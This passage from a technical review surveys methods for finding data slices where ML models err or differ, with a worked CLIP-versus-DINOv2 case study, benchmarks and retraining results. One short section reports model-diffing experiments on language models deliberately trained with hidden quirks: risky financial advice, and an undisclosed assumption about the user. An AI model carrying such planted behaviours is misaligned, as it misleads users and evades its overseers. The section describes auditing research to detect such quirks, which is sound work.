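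Domino therefore missed almost two-thirds of the slices, so finding no slice is weak evidence that a model has no groups it performs poorly on. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether people draw the right conclusions from a slice. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), discussed in a later section, tested this.

### Two other ways to form a slice

A model can get similar-looking inputs wrong for different reasons. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo et al., 2023) introduces InfEmbed, a method for grouping errors by their cause. It clusters test examples whose losses depend on the training data in similar ways. InfEmbed measures this dependence with influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example would change if one training example were removed.

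If only the classifier's final layer counts, the similarity of two examples is

$$(y-p)^\top(y'-p')\;\; x^\top x'$$

where x is the last-layer representation, y the true label written as a list of zeros and a one, and p the predicted probabilities. Take two collapsed lungs to which the model gives a 10% chance of being collapsed. For both, y − p is (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. For one of these and a healthy lung that the model calls collapsed with 90% confidence, it is −1.62. Errors of the same type therefore end up together without any weight like γ to tune. InfEmbed outperformed earlier methods on two benchmarks, but it needs the training data and the model's weights, while Domino needs only predictions.

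Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, measure coherence directly. They link each input to its nearest neighbours in an embedding and count the links inside the slice per member, which they call manifold compactness. This is the average degree that Yang and colleagues used to find dense groups in networks. The search gives each input a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and maximises

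$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss on input i, q_ij is 1 if j is among i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise, and α caps the size of the slice. On a benchmark from Domino's creators, the method placed more examples from the true slice in its top ten than Domino did. The shares were 61% for the method and 53% for Domino on rare slices, 61% and 52% on slices with wrong labels, and 47% and 36% on slices with a misleading cue.

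### Replacing the error with a difference between models

Suppose A and B classify 1,000 photographs as showing either an animal or a vehicle:

| Photographs | Number | A's errors | B's errors | A's error rate minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Snow | 100 | 10 | 40 | −0.30 |
| Everything else | 800 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Both models are 90% accurate, but B is the better choice for anyone with many night photographs. Running slice discovery on each model separately could find this difference, because A does badly on night photographs and B does badly on snow. But both searches would miss a slice on which A is 88% accurate and B is 98% accurate, because A's accuracy there is close to its average and B's is above its average. Separate searches also return slices on which both models do badly, which aren't differences between them.

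The search for compact slices is easy to adapt because it accepts any number as the loss. We can replace ℓ_i with the difference d_i = ℓ_i^A − ℓ_i^B, which is positive where A does worse, then swap the models to find where B does worse. If the weight λ is too large, the search can favor a slice with many links over one where the models differ. For example, with λ = 0.1, a night slice with an average difference of 0.3 and four links per member scores 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7 per member, while a slice with no difference and eight links per member scores 0.8.

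One could extend Domino's mixture model to compare A and B by replacing its prediction term with a single variable that has four values: both right, only A right, only B right, and both wrong. This is better than adding a second prediction term for B, because the mixture model assumes that predictions within a slice are independent of each other, so separate terms wouldn't capture whether A and B fail on the same photographs or different ones.

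Differences in loss can also reflect confidence instead of correctness. If A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.6, both are correct, but their losses are 0.11 and 0.51. A model that is less confident about everything will have a higher loss on almost every input. Comparing error rates avoids this problem but ignores confidence.

A third option is to look for groups where the models' predictions disagree, which requires no labels. In the example, the models disagree on 30 night photographs if A is also wrong on every one that B gets wrong, and on 50 if they are never wrong on the same photograph. Their error rates on the other 800 photographs are equal, but they might disagree on anywhere from none to 100 of them. Disagreement also reveals slices where opposite differences in error rate cancel out. If the search combines night and snow into one slice of poor visibility,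 the models have the same error rate on that slice but disagree on 30–50% of its photographs.

Whichever quantity the search uses, the gap it reports will be too large, because it picks the slices where the gap happens to be widest. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats discovered slices as candidates that require separate validation. Here, that means measuring both error rates again on photographs not used in the search.

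### Which embedding to cluster

The embedding that defines which inputs are similar limits how good the slices can be. Suppose A does badly on night photographs because it ignores lighting and places each one next to daytime photographs of the same subject. Clustering A's embeddings would never isolate the night photographs, even if B's embeddings had a clear cluster for them. Clustering a model's embeddings tends to find the groups that model forms, so using only one model's embeddings can miss groups that only the other model separates.

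Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how much this choice matters for a single model. On photographs, using embeddings from CLIP or another pretrained model instead of the classifier's own activations raised the share of the top ten examples that belonged to the true slice by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for slices with a misleading cue. A model that relies on such a cue probably represents it, so its own activations can reveal the slice.

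A third model's embedding favours neither A nor B, but it may miss distinctions that both make. For instance, an encoder trained on web photographs might ignore chest drains. CLIP is also not neutral if it is one of the two models being compared. Clustering is therefore worth doing three times, with A's embedding, B's and a third model's. A slice that appears only with A's embedding may also be a difference group. Comparing its average similarity in both models would confirm this or rule it out.

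### Rules for data in tables

With tabular data, a rule such as "class = 3 and age < 5" can define a group, so no embedding is necessary. Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy (2018), in *Controversy Rules*, search for rules that pick out regions where several classifiers disagree. One of their measures separates consistent disagreement from noise:

$$\varphi(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} H(\text{row } i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(\text{column } j)$$

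Each row holds the m classifiers' predictions for one case, and each column holds one classifier's predictions for all the cases in S. H is the entropy, which for two labels is 0 when all the predictions are the same and 1 when they are evenly split. If classifier A rejects four loan applicants and classifier B accepts all four, every row has entropy 1 and every column has entropy 0, so the measure is 1. If A accepts only the first and third while B accepts only the second and fourth, they still disagree on every applicant, but the columns also have entropy 1, so the measure is 0.

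Such disagreement is common even among good classifiers. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki, 2021) compared top classifiers whose performance on the same task differed by less than 5%. Depending on the dataset, they disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of cases. The paper counts a disagreement whenever at least one classifier in the pool differs from the rest, so a typical pair probably disagrees less often. Its algorithm, DIG, draws lines between neighbouring training cases and repeatedly halves them to find where disagreement begins and ends. For a given applicant, the result could be a range of incomes within which the decision depends on which model is used.

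*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) describes where two models disagree across a whole dataset. The method labels each case 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree, trains a decision tree to predict that label, and turns the tree's branches into rules. The paper tests this on artificial loan data, comparing a model with a version retrained after a large shift in age, salary and education. The method returned four rules, all for salaries above about 170,000, each covering 1–2% of the cases.

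The tree works well when the disagreement is concentrated. On electricity market data, with at least 1% of the cases in each leaf, it identified 82% of disagreements after an abrupt shift. After small random noise, it identified only 25%. Its accuracy was still 95%, but the models disagreed so rarely that a tree that always predicts agreement would also be highly accurate. Allowing leaves with a single case raised the share of disagreements identified to only 39%, while the average number of rules grew from 2 to about 60.

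*VERBA*, by Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025), replaces the rules with a written description. A language model receives a sample of cases with both classifiers' outputs and describes how the classifiers differ. To score the description, a second language model reads it along with new cases and one classifier's outputs, and predicts the other classifier's outputs. For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20–25% of cases, these predictions were up to 80% accurate, or 90% when the first language model also received the structure of the trees.

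The 80% is little better than copying the first classifier's outputs, which would be right on 75–80% of these cases. Separate scores for agreement and disagreement are more informative. In a test with logistic regression, the second language model was right on 64% of the cases where the classifiers disagreed and 83% of those where they agreed. It therefore departed from the first classifier's answer far more often when the classifiers disagreed, so the description did contain useful information.

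### Comparing language models by skill and context

Language models with nearly equal overall scores can also differ widely on particular skills. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared three models that have since been superseded, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 12 benchmarks. Their overall accuracies were within 0.4% of each other, but Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law.

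To form the slices, they had GPT-4o solve about 46,000 questions step by step and name the skill each step required. Questions that share a skill form a slice, even if they come from different benchmarks and look nothing alike. This gave 278 slices with at least 100 questions each, or 332 after merging skills with nearly identical names. GPT-4o was also one of the models being compared, but other models judged its skill labels relevant about as often when it answered the question wrongly as when it answered correctly.

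With hundreds of slices, some as small as 100 questions, a few large gaps would appear by chance. Stronger evidence comes from using the gaps to choose a model for new questions. Moayeri and colleagues sent each question to the model that had done best on the relevant skills, measured only on the other questions, and accuracy rose by about 3%.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) combines two-model slice discovery with a sparse autoencoder to find finer contexts. For each of about 80 million words of text, it takes a 768-number embedding from a third model, Longformer, and appends the probabilities that the two language models gave the word. The autoencoder would tend to ignore two numbers out of 770, so the method scales up the probabilities until they make up 70% of the input's magnitude. This weighting plays the same role as γ in Domino. The words that most activate each feature form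 a slice, which the method keeps if the two models' probabilities differ enough.

Comparing Llama 2 with OLMo 2 at the same size produced the most features, although this pair had the smallest difference in perplexity (9.86 and 9.80 for the smaller versions). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text overall. Llama was better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and OLMo was better at predicting certain separators. The chat version of Llama 2 had a much worse perplexity than the base model, 13.9 against 9.9, but 17 of the 26 features for that pair showed contexts where the chat version did better.

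Differences in how two models predict existing text may not appear in what they write, so Tjuatja and Neubig also compared 500 texts written by each of the larger Llama and OLMo models. Based on the features, they chose eight strings they expected one model to use more often than the other. For six of them, the frequencies differed significantly in the expected direction.

Looking only at errors would miss some differences in output. *PromptSplit*, the kernel method for comparing generators, found that Qwen 3 answered "Morgan Freeman" to a group of questions about who played a character, including Kelly in *Saved by the Bell* and the voice of Gaston in *Beauty and the Beast*. Gemma 3 gave a different name for each question. Both models got all four of the questions shown wrong, so their error rates on these questions are the same even though their answers follow different patterns. The method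 finds this group because the prompts are similar and Qwen's answers to them are identical.

Comparing outputs also has a limit, which Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran into in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* with two models trained to have known quirks. They collected the models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chats and described the differences in two ways. In the first, they had a language model list the differences for each prompt, then clustered those differences. In the second, they passed the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers. They tested the descriptions on 500 new prompts.

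Both methods detected a version of Qwen trained to give risky financial advice. The description of harmful advice always pointed to the right model, but it applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts. Neither method detected that a version of Gemma had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. If so, comparing representations would find a difference that doesn't show up in the outputs.

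### Comparing how models use their training data

Besides their representations and predictions, two models can be compared by the training examples that their predictions depend on. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses these examples to compare two learning algorithms, meaning complete training procedures, such as training with and without random cropping of the images.

For each algorithm, they train many models on random subsets of the same training set. For each test image x, they then fit a linear regression that predicts the models' output on x from which training images each model had seen:

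$$\mathbb{E}[f(x,S')] \approx \theta_x \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S'}$$

The list 1_S′ has a 1 for every training image in the subset S′ and a 0 for the rest. The list θ_x, called a datamodel, shows how much each training image affects the output on x. Each position in a datamodel corresponds to the same training image for both algorithms, so their datamodels can be compared directly, unlike two models' embeddings.

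The next step scales both lists to length 1 and removes from the first whatever it shares with the second:

$$\theta_x^{(1\setminus 2)} = \theta_x^{(1)} - \bigl(\theta_x^{(1)}\cdot\theta_x^{(2)}\bigr)\,\theta_x^{(2)}$$

Suppose there are three training images: a spider on a wall, a spider on a web and a lizard. For a new picture of a spider, the first algorithm has the list (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the second has (1, 0, 0). Their inner product is 0.8, so the remainder is (0.8, 0.6, 0) − (0.8, 0, 0) = (0, 0.6, 0), which shows that only the first algorithm relies on the image of the spider on a web.

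Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these remainders vary most across the test images. The images that align best with one direction form a distinguishing subpopulation. A person guesses which feature these images share, adds it to other images, and measures how the predictions of both sets of models change.

Shah and colleagues tried this on three pairs of algorithms:

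| Comparison | Added feature | Effect on the models' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| With and without data augmentation (random crops and flips) | Faint spider web | "Spider" rose by 11% with augmentation and 1% without |
| With and without data augmentation | Faint yellow polka dots | "Salamander" rose by 14% with augmentation and 2% without |
| With and without pre-training on ImageNet | Yellow square | "Landbird" rose by 12% without pre-training and fell with it |
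| With and without pre-training on ImageNet | Human face in the background | "Landbird" rose by up to 4% with pre-training and hardly changed without it |
| Small and large learning rate (with large and small batches) | Black-and-white patch | "Dog" rose by 14% with the small rate and 9% with the large one |
| Small and large learning rate (with large and small batches) | Two high-contrast rectangles | "Truck" rose by 7% with the small rate and 2% with the large one |

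Augmentation raised average accuracy from 81% to 89% but also made the models more dependent on spider webs, which comparing accuracy alone would not reveal. Adding the feature gives stronger evidence than looking at the images, because it tests whether the feature changes the predictions.

Shah and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only test images on which the two algorithms' predictions agreed, and found similar directions. Two algorithms can therefore make the same predictions while relying on different parts of the training data, and a search for disagreement would miss this difference.

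The main drawback is the compute needed to train all the models on subsets. Shah and colleagues recovered similar subpopulations with a tenth of the models, but even that takes far more compute than running two trained models on a reference set. The method also needs both algorithms to use the same training set, so it can't compare CLIP with DINOv2.

Even with a shared training set, the results describe what each training procedure tends to produce, not the particular models someone has downloaded. Averaging over many training runs removes differences caused only by the random seed, but those differences still affect anyone using two fixed models. Influence functions, which InfEmbed uses, estimate the effect of each training example on a single trained model. If two fixed models share a training set, subtracting their influence lists in the same way would approximate the comparison with less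 compute, but it would mix differences between the procedures with differences between seeds.

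## A worked case: CLIP and DINOv2

Researchers have compared CLIP and DINOv2 using SPEC, KODA, and searches for pairs of images. Several teams have also retrained CLIP to resemble DINOv2 more closely. These results let us check whether the methods find the same differences, and whether removing those differences improves anything.

### How the two models learned

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. It learned from about 400 million images with captions from the web. For a batch of N images, training minimises

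$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

together with the same expression for matching captions to images. Here u_i is the embedding of image i, v_i is the embedding of its caption, and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes close matches. The loss falls as each image moves closer to its own caption than to the others. Suppose two photographs have the caption "a dog on a lawn", but the dog faces left in one and right in the other. Separating them does nothing to reduce the loss. Reading a shop sign probably does, because captions often repeat the words in a picture.

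DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from 142 million images without captions. During training, the network and a slowly changing copy receive different crops of the same image, and the network learns to match the copy's output. It also learns to predict the copy's output for patches hidden from the network. A detail can therefore affect the embedding even if no caption would mention it.

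### Pairs that CLIP barely separates

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for images that CLIP confuses. They searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP (model A) and below 0.6 in DINOv2 (model B). They call these CLIP-blind pairs.

They then looked at the pairs and wrote questions about the visible differences, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" The resulting benchmark, Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. It tests language models that accept images, many of which use CLIP as their image encoder. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%.

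All the models tested scored below 25%, the level expected from chance, except GPT-4V and Gemini, whose versions from that time are long superseded. A model that can't tell the two images in a pair apart would be expected to score below chance, because it gives the same answer twice, gets only one question right, and earns no credit for the pair. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their mistakes were independent.

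The cosine thresholds alone prove little, and the errors on easy questions are better evidence that information is missing. Tong and colleagues apply their thresholds to cosines, not to neighbour ranks, so some pairs above 0.95 might not be especially close compared with other pairs in CLIP. In the earlier example of a shared offset, unrelated images had a cosine of 0.9, and a cosine of 0.95 corresponded to an original cosine of only 0.5.

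To summarise the failures, Tong and colleagues gave the questions and answer options to GPT-4 and asked for general patterns. It named nine:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- positional and relational context
- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

These patterns aren't difference groups. Two dogs facing opposite ways and two buses facing opposite ways both belong to "orientation", but CLIP may place the dogs far from the buses. The patterns also partly reflect which differences people noticed and how they described them, because GPT-4 worked from their questions.

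Tong and colleagues also made a version, MMVP-VLM, for models like CLIP that match images to text. It has 15 pairs for each pattern, or 135 in total, and a model must match both images in a pair to the right descriptions. Among the ten CLIP-type models they tested, larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and state. The best model scored 39.3%, while the largest, with five billion parameters, scored 33.3%.

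Two language models built on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. With only nine patterns, a correlation of that size is barely significant, and some patterns may be harder for every model. Changing the encoder is a better test of whether CLIP causes the failures. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's features into LLaVA's visual input, its MMVP score rose with DINOv2's share of the mixture until that share reached about three-quarters. LLaVA also became worse at following instructions, a problem they avoided by interleaving the two models' features instead of adding them. This test still favours DINOv2, because MMVP contains only pairs that DINOv2 separates.

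### Words, breeds and postures

Jalali and colleagues ran SPEC, which subtracts one similarity matrix from the other, on pictures with overlaid text. This was a planted difference, because earlier research had shown that CLIP gives priority to text pasted onto a picture, so they knew what SPEC should find. CLIP's groups followed the words, while DINOv2's followed the pictured objects.

This doesn't mean that CLIP ignores the objects. When Jalali and colleagues examined CLIP alone, using kernel PCA, its groups depended on both words and objects. Subtraction hides the part that the models share. Suppose CLIP gives two images a similarity of 0.6 for having the same word plus 0.4 for showing the same object, while DINOv2 gives them 1 for the same object and ignores the word. The differences are then:

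| What the two images share | CLIP | DINOv2 | CLIP minus DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and object | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Word only | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Object only | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SPEC would report words for CLIP and objects for DINOv2, even though CLIP also groups by object.

Jalali and colleagues found a difference between the models in photographs that nobody had altered to create one. They used ImageWoof, a set of dog breeds from ImageNet. DINOv2 grouped the dogs by breed, while CLIP grouped them by posture. For example, one CLIP group contained only standing dogs, of different breeds. The breeds are easy to check against ImageNet's labels, but posture isn't labeled, so the interpretation of CLIP's groups rests on looking at the top images.

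SPEC also found differences on 70,000 photographs of human faces. DINOv2 grouped people in graduation caps, people in sunglasses, and pictures with a second person partly in the frame more strongly than CLIP did. CLIP grouped children more strongly. On MS-COCO, CLIP more strongly grouped pictures of surfing, and DINOv2 pictures of tennis.

Jalali and colleagues checked some of these groups by averaging the embeddings of a group's top four images, then ranking eight other images, four from the group and four random, by their similarity to that average. For the black cats described earlier, DINOv2 ranked the members first, but CLIP ranked some random cats above members. With so few images, this only weakly suggests that CLIP groups cats of all colours together rather than scattering the black ones.

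### Do the methods agree?

KODA, a method by Wu and colleagues, limits how strongly the second model may form a group. Like SPEC, it found that DINOv2 groups dogs by breed. This agreement gives the result limited support, because both methods used Gaussian kernels on the same kind of photographs and chose the bandwidths the same way.

The results of the pair search and SPEC are harder to reconcile. In SPEC's results, CLIP is sensitive to a dog's posture, but in the pair search it often fails to distinguish which way a dog is facing. Captions might explain both results, because people write "a dog standing" more often than "a dog facing left". The results seem to conflict even more on text. CLIP groups images by large pasted words, but the CLIP model used for the pair search got only one of the 15 text pairs right in MMVP-VLM. The selection of pairs is enough to explain this, because the search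 kept only images that CLIP places close together and so excluded every pair that text had moved apart.

DINOv2 also gives two results that seem to conflict. It groups dogs of one breed together, yet it can give two nearly identical scenes a cosine similarity below 0.6. Both are possible if dogs of different breeds have much lower similarities still. Grouping depends on how a group's members compare with all the other inputs, while the pair search applies the same threshold to every pair.

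Captions don't explain every result either. Tennis is as likely as surfing to appear in a caption, but CLIP grouped only the surfing images more strongly than DINOv2 did. The pair search and SPEC produced compatible findings, but neither replicates the other because they used different collections of images. A direct test would be to run SPEC on the images that Tong and colleagues searched and check whether both images in a CLIP-blind pair usually fall in the same CLIP-specific group.

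### Retraining CLIP to match DINOv2

If these differences are weaknesses in CLIP, reducing them should make it more useful. Jalali and colleagues' method for this, SPEC-align, adds a penalty to CLIP's usual loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \beta\,\max_i|\lambda_i(\Lambda)|$$

Here θ stands for CLIP's weights, and the penalty is the SPEC-diff score. Each training step finds the eigenvalue of largest magnitude and adjusts CLIP to reduce that magnitude, which reduces the strongest current disagreement with DINOv2. The step uses the gradient of |u_leftᵀ Γ u_right|, where Γ is the small matrix from the earlier algorithm, and u_left and u_right are its left and right eigenvectors for that eigenvalue, scaled so that their inner product is 1.

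They then froze the retrained image encoder and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.20% to 73.93%, compared with 78.99% for DINOv2. An appendix reports a smaller rise, from 73.50% to 76.45%. With either set of figures, retraining closed more than half the gap to DINOv2. The paper is also inconsistent about the training images, which are ImageNet in the main text and MS-COCO in the appendix. The difference matters because training on ImageNet could improve ImageNet accuracy by making CLIP more familiar with that kind of picture.

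After retraining, CLIP grouped the overlaid-text images mainly by object. It grouped dog photographs by breed, but the groups still reflected posture, the number of dogs and their contact with people.

Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models*, match all the similarities instead of the largest disagreement:

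$$\min_\theta\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\bigl[(k_{\text{CLIP}}(i,j)-k_{\text{DINO}}(i,j))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[\|f_\theta(i)-f_{\theta_0}(i)\|^2\bigr]$$

The first term compares the two models' similarities for random pairs of images. A pair with a similarity of 0.95 in CLIP and 0.55 in DINOv2 adds 0.16 to the average, while a pair at 0.30 and 0.25 adds only 0.0025. The second term keeps each new embedding f_θ(i) close to the original f_θ₀(i), so that it still works with CLIP's unchanged text encoder. Without the second term, accuracy at matching images to class names fell below that of the original CLIP.

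This training needs only images. Gong and colleagues used ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, and training one version of CLIP took about 30 hours on two graphics cards. Accuracy on MMVP-VLM rose from 12.59% to 15.56%, from 17.78% to 20.74% and from 19.26% to 21.48% for three versions of CLIP. These gains are equal to four, four and three more correct pairs out of 135.

They also put a retrained encoder into LLaVA, which raised LLaVA's MMVP score from 23.33% to 24.67%, or by two pairs out of 150. Fine-tuning the language model as well raised the score to 34.00%. Their MMVP results don't include a fine-tuned language model with the original CLIP encoder, so this larger gain may have little to do with DINOv2.

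Wu and colleagues applied the same kind of training to images that KODA had selected. They fine-tuned CLIP on the face photographs in groups that DINOv2 forms and CLIP doesn't. They then clustered the embeddings with K-means and compared the clusters with KODA's groups using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The score rose from 0.25 to 0.78, close to DINOv2's 0.83. In a similar experiment on captioned photographs, with BLIP as the model to match, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.91, compared with 0.96 for BLIP.

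These scores come from the same images that Wu and colleagues used for fine-tuning, so they show that fine-tuning can make CLIP reproduce the chosen groups, but not that CLIP learned a general concept. Testing the fine-tuned CLIP on images of other people in graduation caps would show whether it had.

### Were the difference groups the cause?

An improvement after retraining doesn't show that the difference groups had been limiting CLIP's performance, because CLIP received extra training, new images and the influence of a second model at the same time. SPEC-align's penalty also probably acts mostly on broad differences, since a group that makes up 1% of the data would have only one or two members in a batch of 128 images. Gong and colleagues' method doesn't identify groups.

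A convincing control would train several copies of CLIP for the same number of steps. Suppose CLIP starts at 67% accuracy and reaches 70% with further training without DINOv2, 73% with training that also matches DINOv2 on random images, and 74% with the same number of images from the difference groups. Choosing the groups would then account for only one of the seven points gained. If the groups matter, the extra gain should also be largest on new images of the same kind, such as dogs of the breeds that CLIP used to mix up.

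None of these alignment experiments compares group images with random ones, but two of them give part of the answer. Gong and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with another image model, MLCD. Average accuracy at matching images to class names across 11 datasets rose from 65.26% to 66.54% with DINOv2 and to 66.26% with MLCD. For a higher-resolution CLIP, MLCD did slightly better than DINOv2 (67.25% against 67.13%), so most of the gain doesn't depend on anything specific to DINOv2.

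Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, tested the contribution of DINOv2 directly. Their method, ComCLIP, combines further training on captions, a term that keeps embeddings close to the original, and a term that makes CLIP rank the images in a batch by similarity as DINOv2 does. They ran it with and without the DINOv2 term, three times each, and trained simple classifiers on five datasets:

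| Version of CLIP | Original accuracy | Retrained without DINOv2 | Retrained with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (ViT-B/16) | 44.70% | 48.54% | 48.94% |
| Larger (ViT-L/14) | 54.90% | 56.36% | 57.12% |

DINOv2 accounts for about a third of the larger model's gain and a tenth of the smaller model's, though the smaller model's difference could be due to chance. The method differs from SPEC-align, so these proportions may not apply there, but they show that a simple before-and-after comparison can greatly overstate DINOv2's contribution.

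### Later results on the pair benchmark

Wang and colleagues also repeated Gong and colleagues' kernel alignment on ImageNet, using the published code and settings. MMVP-VLM accuracy stayed at 17.78% for the larger CLIP and fell from 12.59% to 11.85% for the smaller one. These were single runs, but they cast doubt on the gain of 2 to 3 points that Gong and colleagues reported.

The benchmark is too small to settle the matter. One pair is worth 0.74 points overall and 6.67 points within a pattern. Three runs of ComCLIP on the smaller model, differing only in random seed, got 16, 20 and 24 pairs right. Even separate evaluations of the same unmodified model can disagree by two pairs:

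| Model | Correct pairs out of 135 | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 26 | Tong and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 24 | Gong and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| The same with kernel alignment | 28 | Gong and colleagues |
| The same with kernel alignment | 24 | Wang and colleagues |
| The same with ComCLIP | 32.7 (average of three runs) | Wang and colleagues |
| SigLIP | 51 | Tong and colleagues |
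| SigLIP | 53 | Wang and colleagues |
| SigLIP with ComCLIP | 56 | Wang and colleagues |

Results for single patterns are noisier still. In Tong and colleagues' tests, a CLIP model with higher image resolution scored 20% on colour and the standard version scored 53%, a difference of only five pairs. Their conclusion that scale doesn't help with seven of the nine patterns therefore rests on very little data per pattern.

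CLIP can improve on these pairs without DINOv2. In *un2CLIP*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take a generator that produces images from CLIP embeddings, freeze it, and train CLIP so that its embeddings help the generator reproduce the original image more accurately. This rewards CLIP for keeping visual detail. They report a significant improvement on MMVP-VLM, so the details that CLIP misses are not just a peculiarity of how DINOv2 arranges images.

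Newer models' higher scores are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues note that the pairs were adversarial to the original CLIP, chosen because it places them close together. Another model could score higher on them and still have just as many blind pairs of its own. This selection may partly explain SigLIP's lead over CLIP.

There is little direct evidence on whether encoders from 2025 and 2026 still differ from DINOv2 in these ways. ComCLIP, from 2026, still fails about three-quarters of the pairs when it starts from the original CLIP, but it is a modified version of an old model. Wu and colleagues (2026) include the newer SigLIP 2 but compare it with CLIP, not DINOv2. Answering the question would require repeating the pair search and the group search with SigLIP 2 in place of CLIP. The pair search should use neighbour ranks or matched scales instead of the same cosine thresholds.

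## Testing whether a group means anything

A search for difference groups returns the inputs that best fit the description "close together in A and far apart in B". Evaluating a group by measuring how close those same inputs are in each model is circular. The measure repeats the rule that selected the group, so the result will look good whatever the group contains.

Suppose the only differences between A and B are small, unrelated ones in where they place individual photographs. We draw 1,000 random sets of ten photographs and subtract B's average similarity from A's in each set. If these gaps average zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest will typically be about 0.065, more than three standard deviations from zero. The ten photographs in that set really are closer together in A, but they have nothing in common, and a different ten photographs would not repeat the gap. SPEC and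 KODA in effect search far more than 1,000 sets, so they have more chances to find a gap like this.

### The published checks

RDX's binary success rate, the share of image pairs in a grid that are closer in A than in B, is circular in this way. So is the ratio of A-score to B-score that Wu and colleagues use to compare KODA with SPEC. A high value on either measure confirms that the method found what it was searching for. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn against optimising the success rate and recommend always looking at the images. This helps to catch groups that score well but make no sense, though a person can also see a pattern in a meaningless group.

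Jalali and colleagues checked SPEC's groups against K-means clusters. They ran K-means 50 times on each model's embeddings and measured its agreement with SPEC's groups by adjusted mutual information (AMI), the score that Wu and colleagues later used for their fine-tuned CLIP. For two ways U and V of sorting the same inputs, a common version is

$$\mathrm{AMI}(U,V)=\frac{I(U,V)-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12\bigl[H(U)+H(V)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}[I]}, \qquad I(U,V)=\sum_{u,v}p(u,v)\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

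Here p(u,v) is the share of inputs with label u in U and label v in V. The mutual information I measures how much knowing an input's label in one sorting reduces uncertainty about its label in the other. H is the entropy of a sorting, and 𝔼[I] is the average mutual information between random sortings with the same group sizes.

For example, suppose 100 photographs come from two difference groups of 50, and K-means returns two clusters of 50, each with 45 photographs from one group and 5 from the other. The mutual information is 0.53 bits, each entropy is 1 bit, and random sortings average about 0.01 bits of mutual information, so the AMI is 0.53. An AMI of about a half can therefore mean that the two sortings agree on 90% of the inputs. The correction for chance matters most when there are many small clusters. If K-means put every photograph in its own cluster, the mutual information would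 be 1 bit, the maximum here, but random sortings of that kind would also have 1 bit, so the AMI would be 0.

SPEC's groups agreed better with K-means in the model that was supposed to form them, as expected for groups selected to be tight in that model and loose in the other. Averaging over 50 runs reduces the effect of K-means' random starting centres, but the runs are not independent confirmations because they all use the same inputs and groups. The check can still reveal a faulty search. K-means works on the embeddings themselves, so a group that arose only from a poor random-feature approximation of the kernel would probably agree poorly with K-means in both models.

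Jalali and colleagues also checked SPEC's groups with the ranking test described earlier, which uses eight images, four from the group and four random. They ran it on two groups of animal faces and two of human faces. DINOv2 separated the members from the random images, while CLIP ranked some random images above members, including faces without the graduation cap or sunglasses that defined the group.

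DINOv2 was likely to put the four members in the top four places, because SPEC had selected them for being close together in DINOv2. A random ordering would do so only once in 70 tries, but that figure overstates the strength of the evidence. CLIP's result is also hard to interpret, because a single misplaced image counts as a failure. The comparison would be more informative with hundreds of cats that SPEC had not selected.

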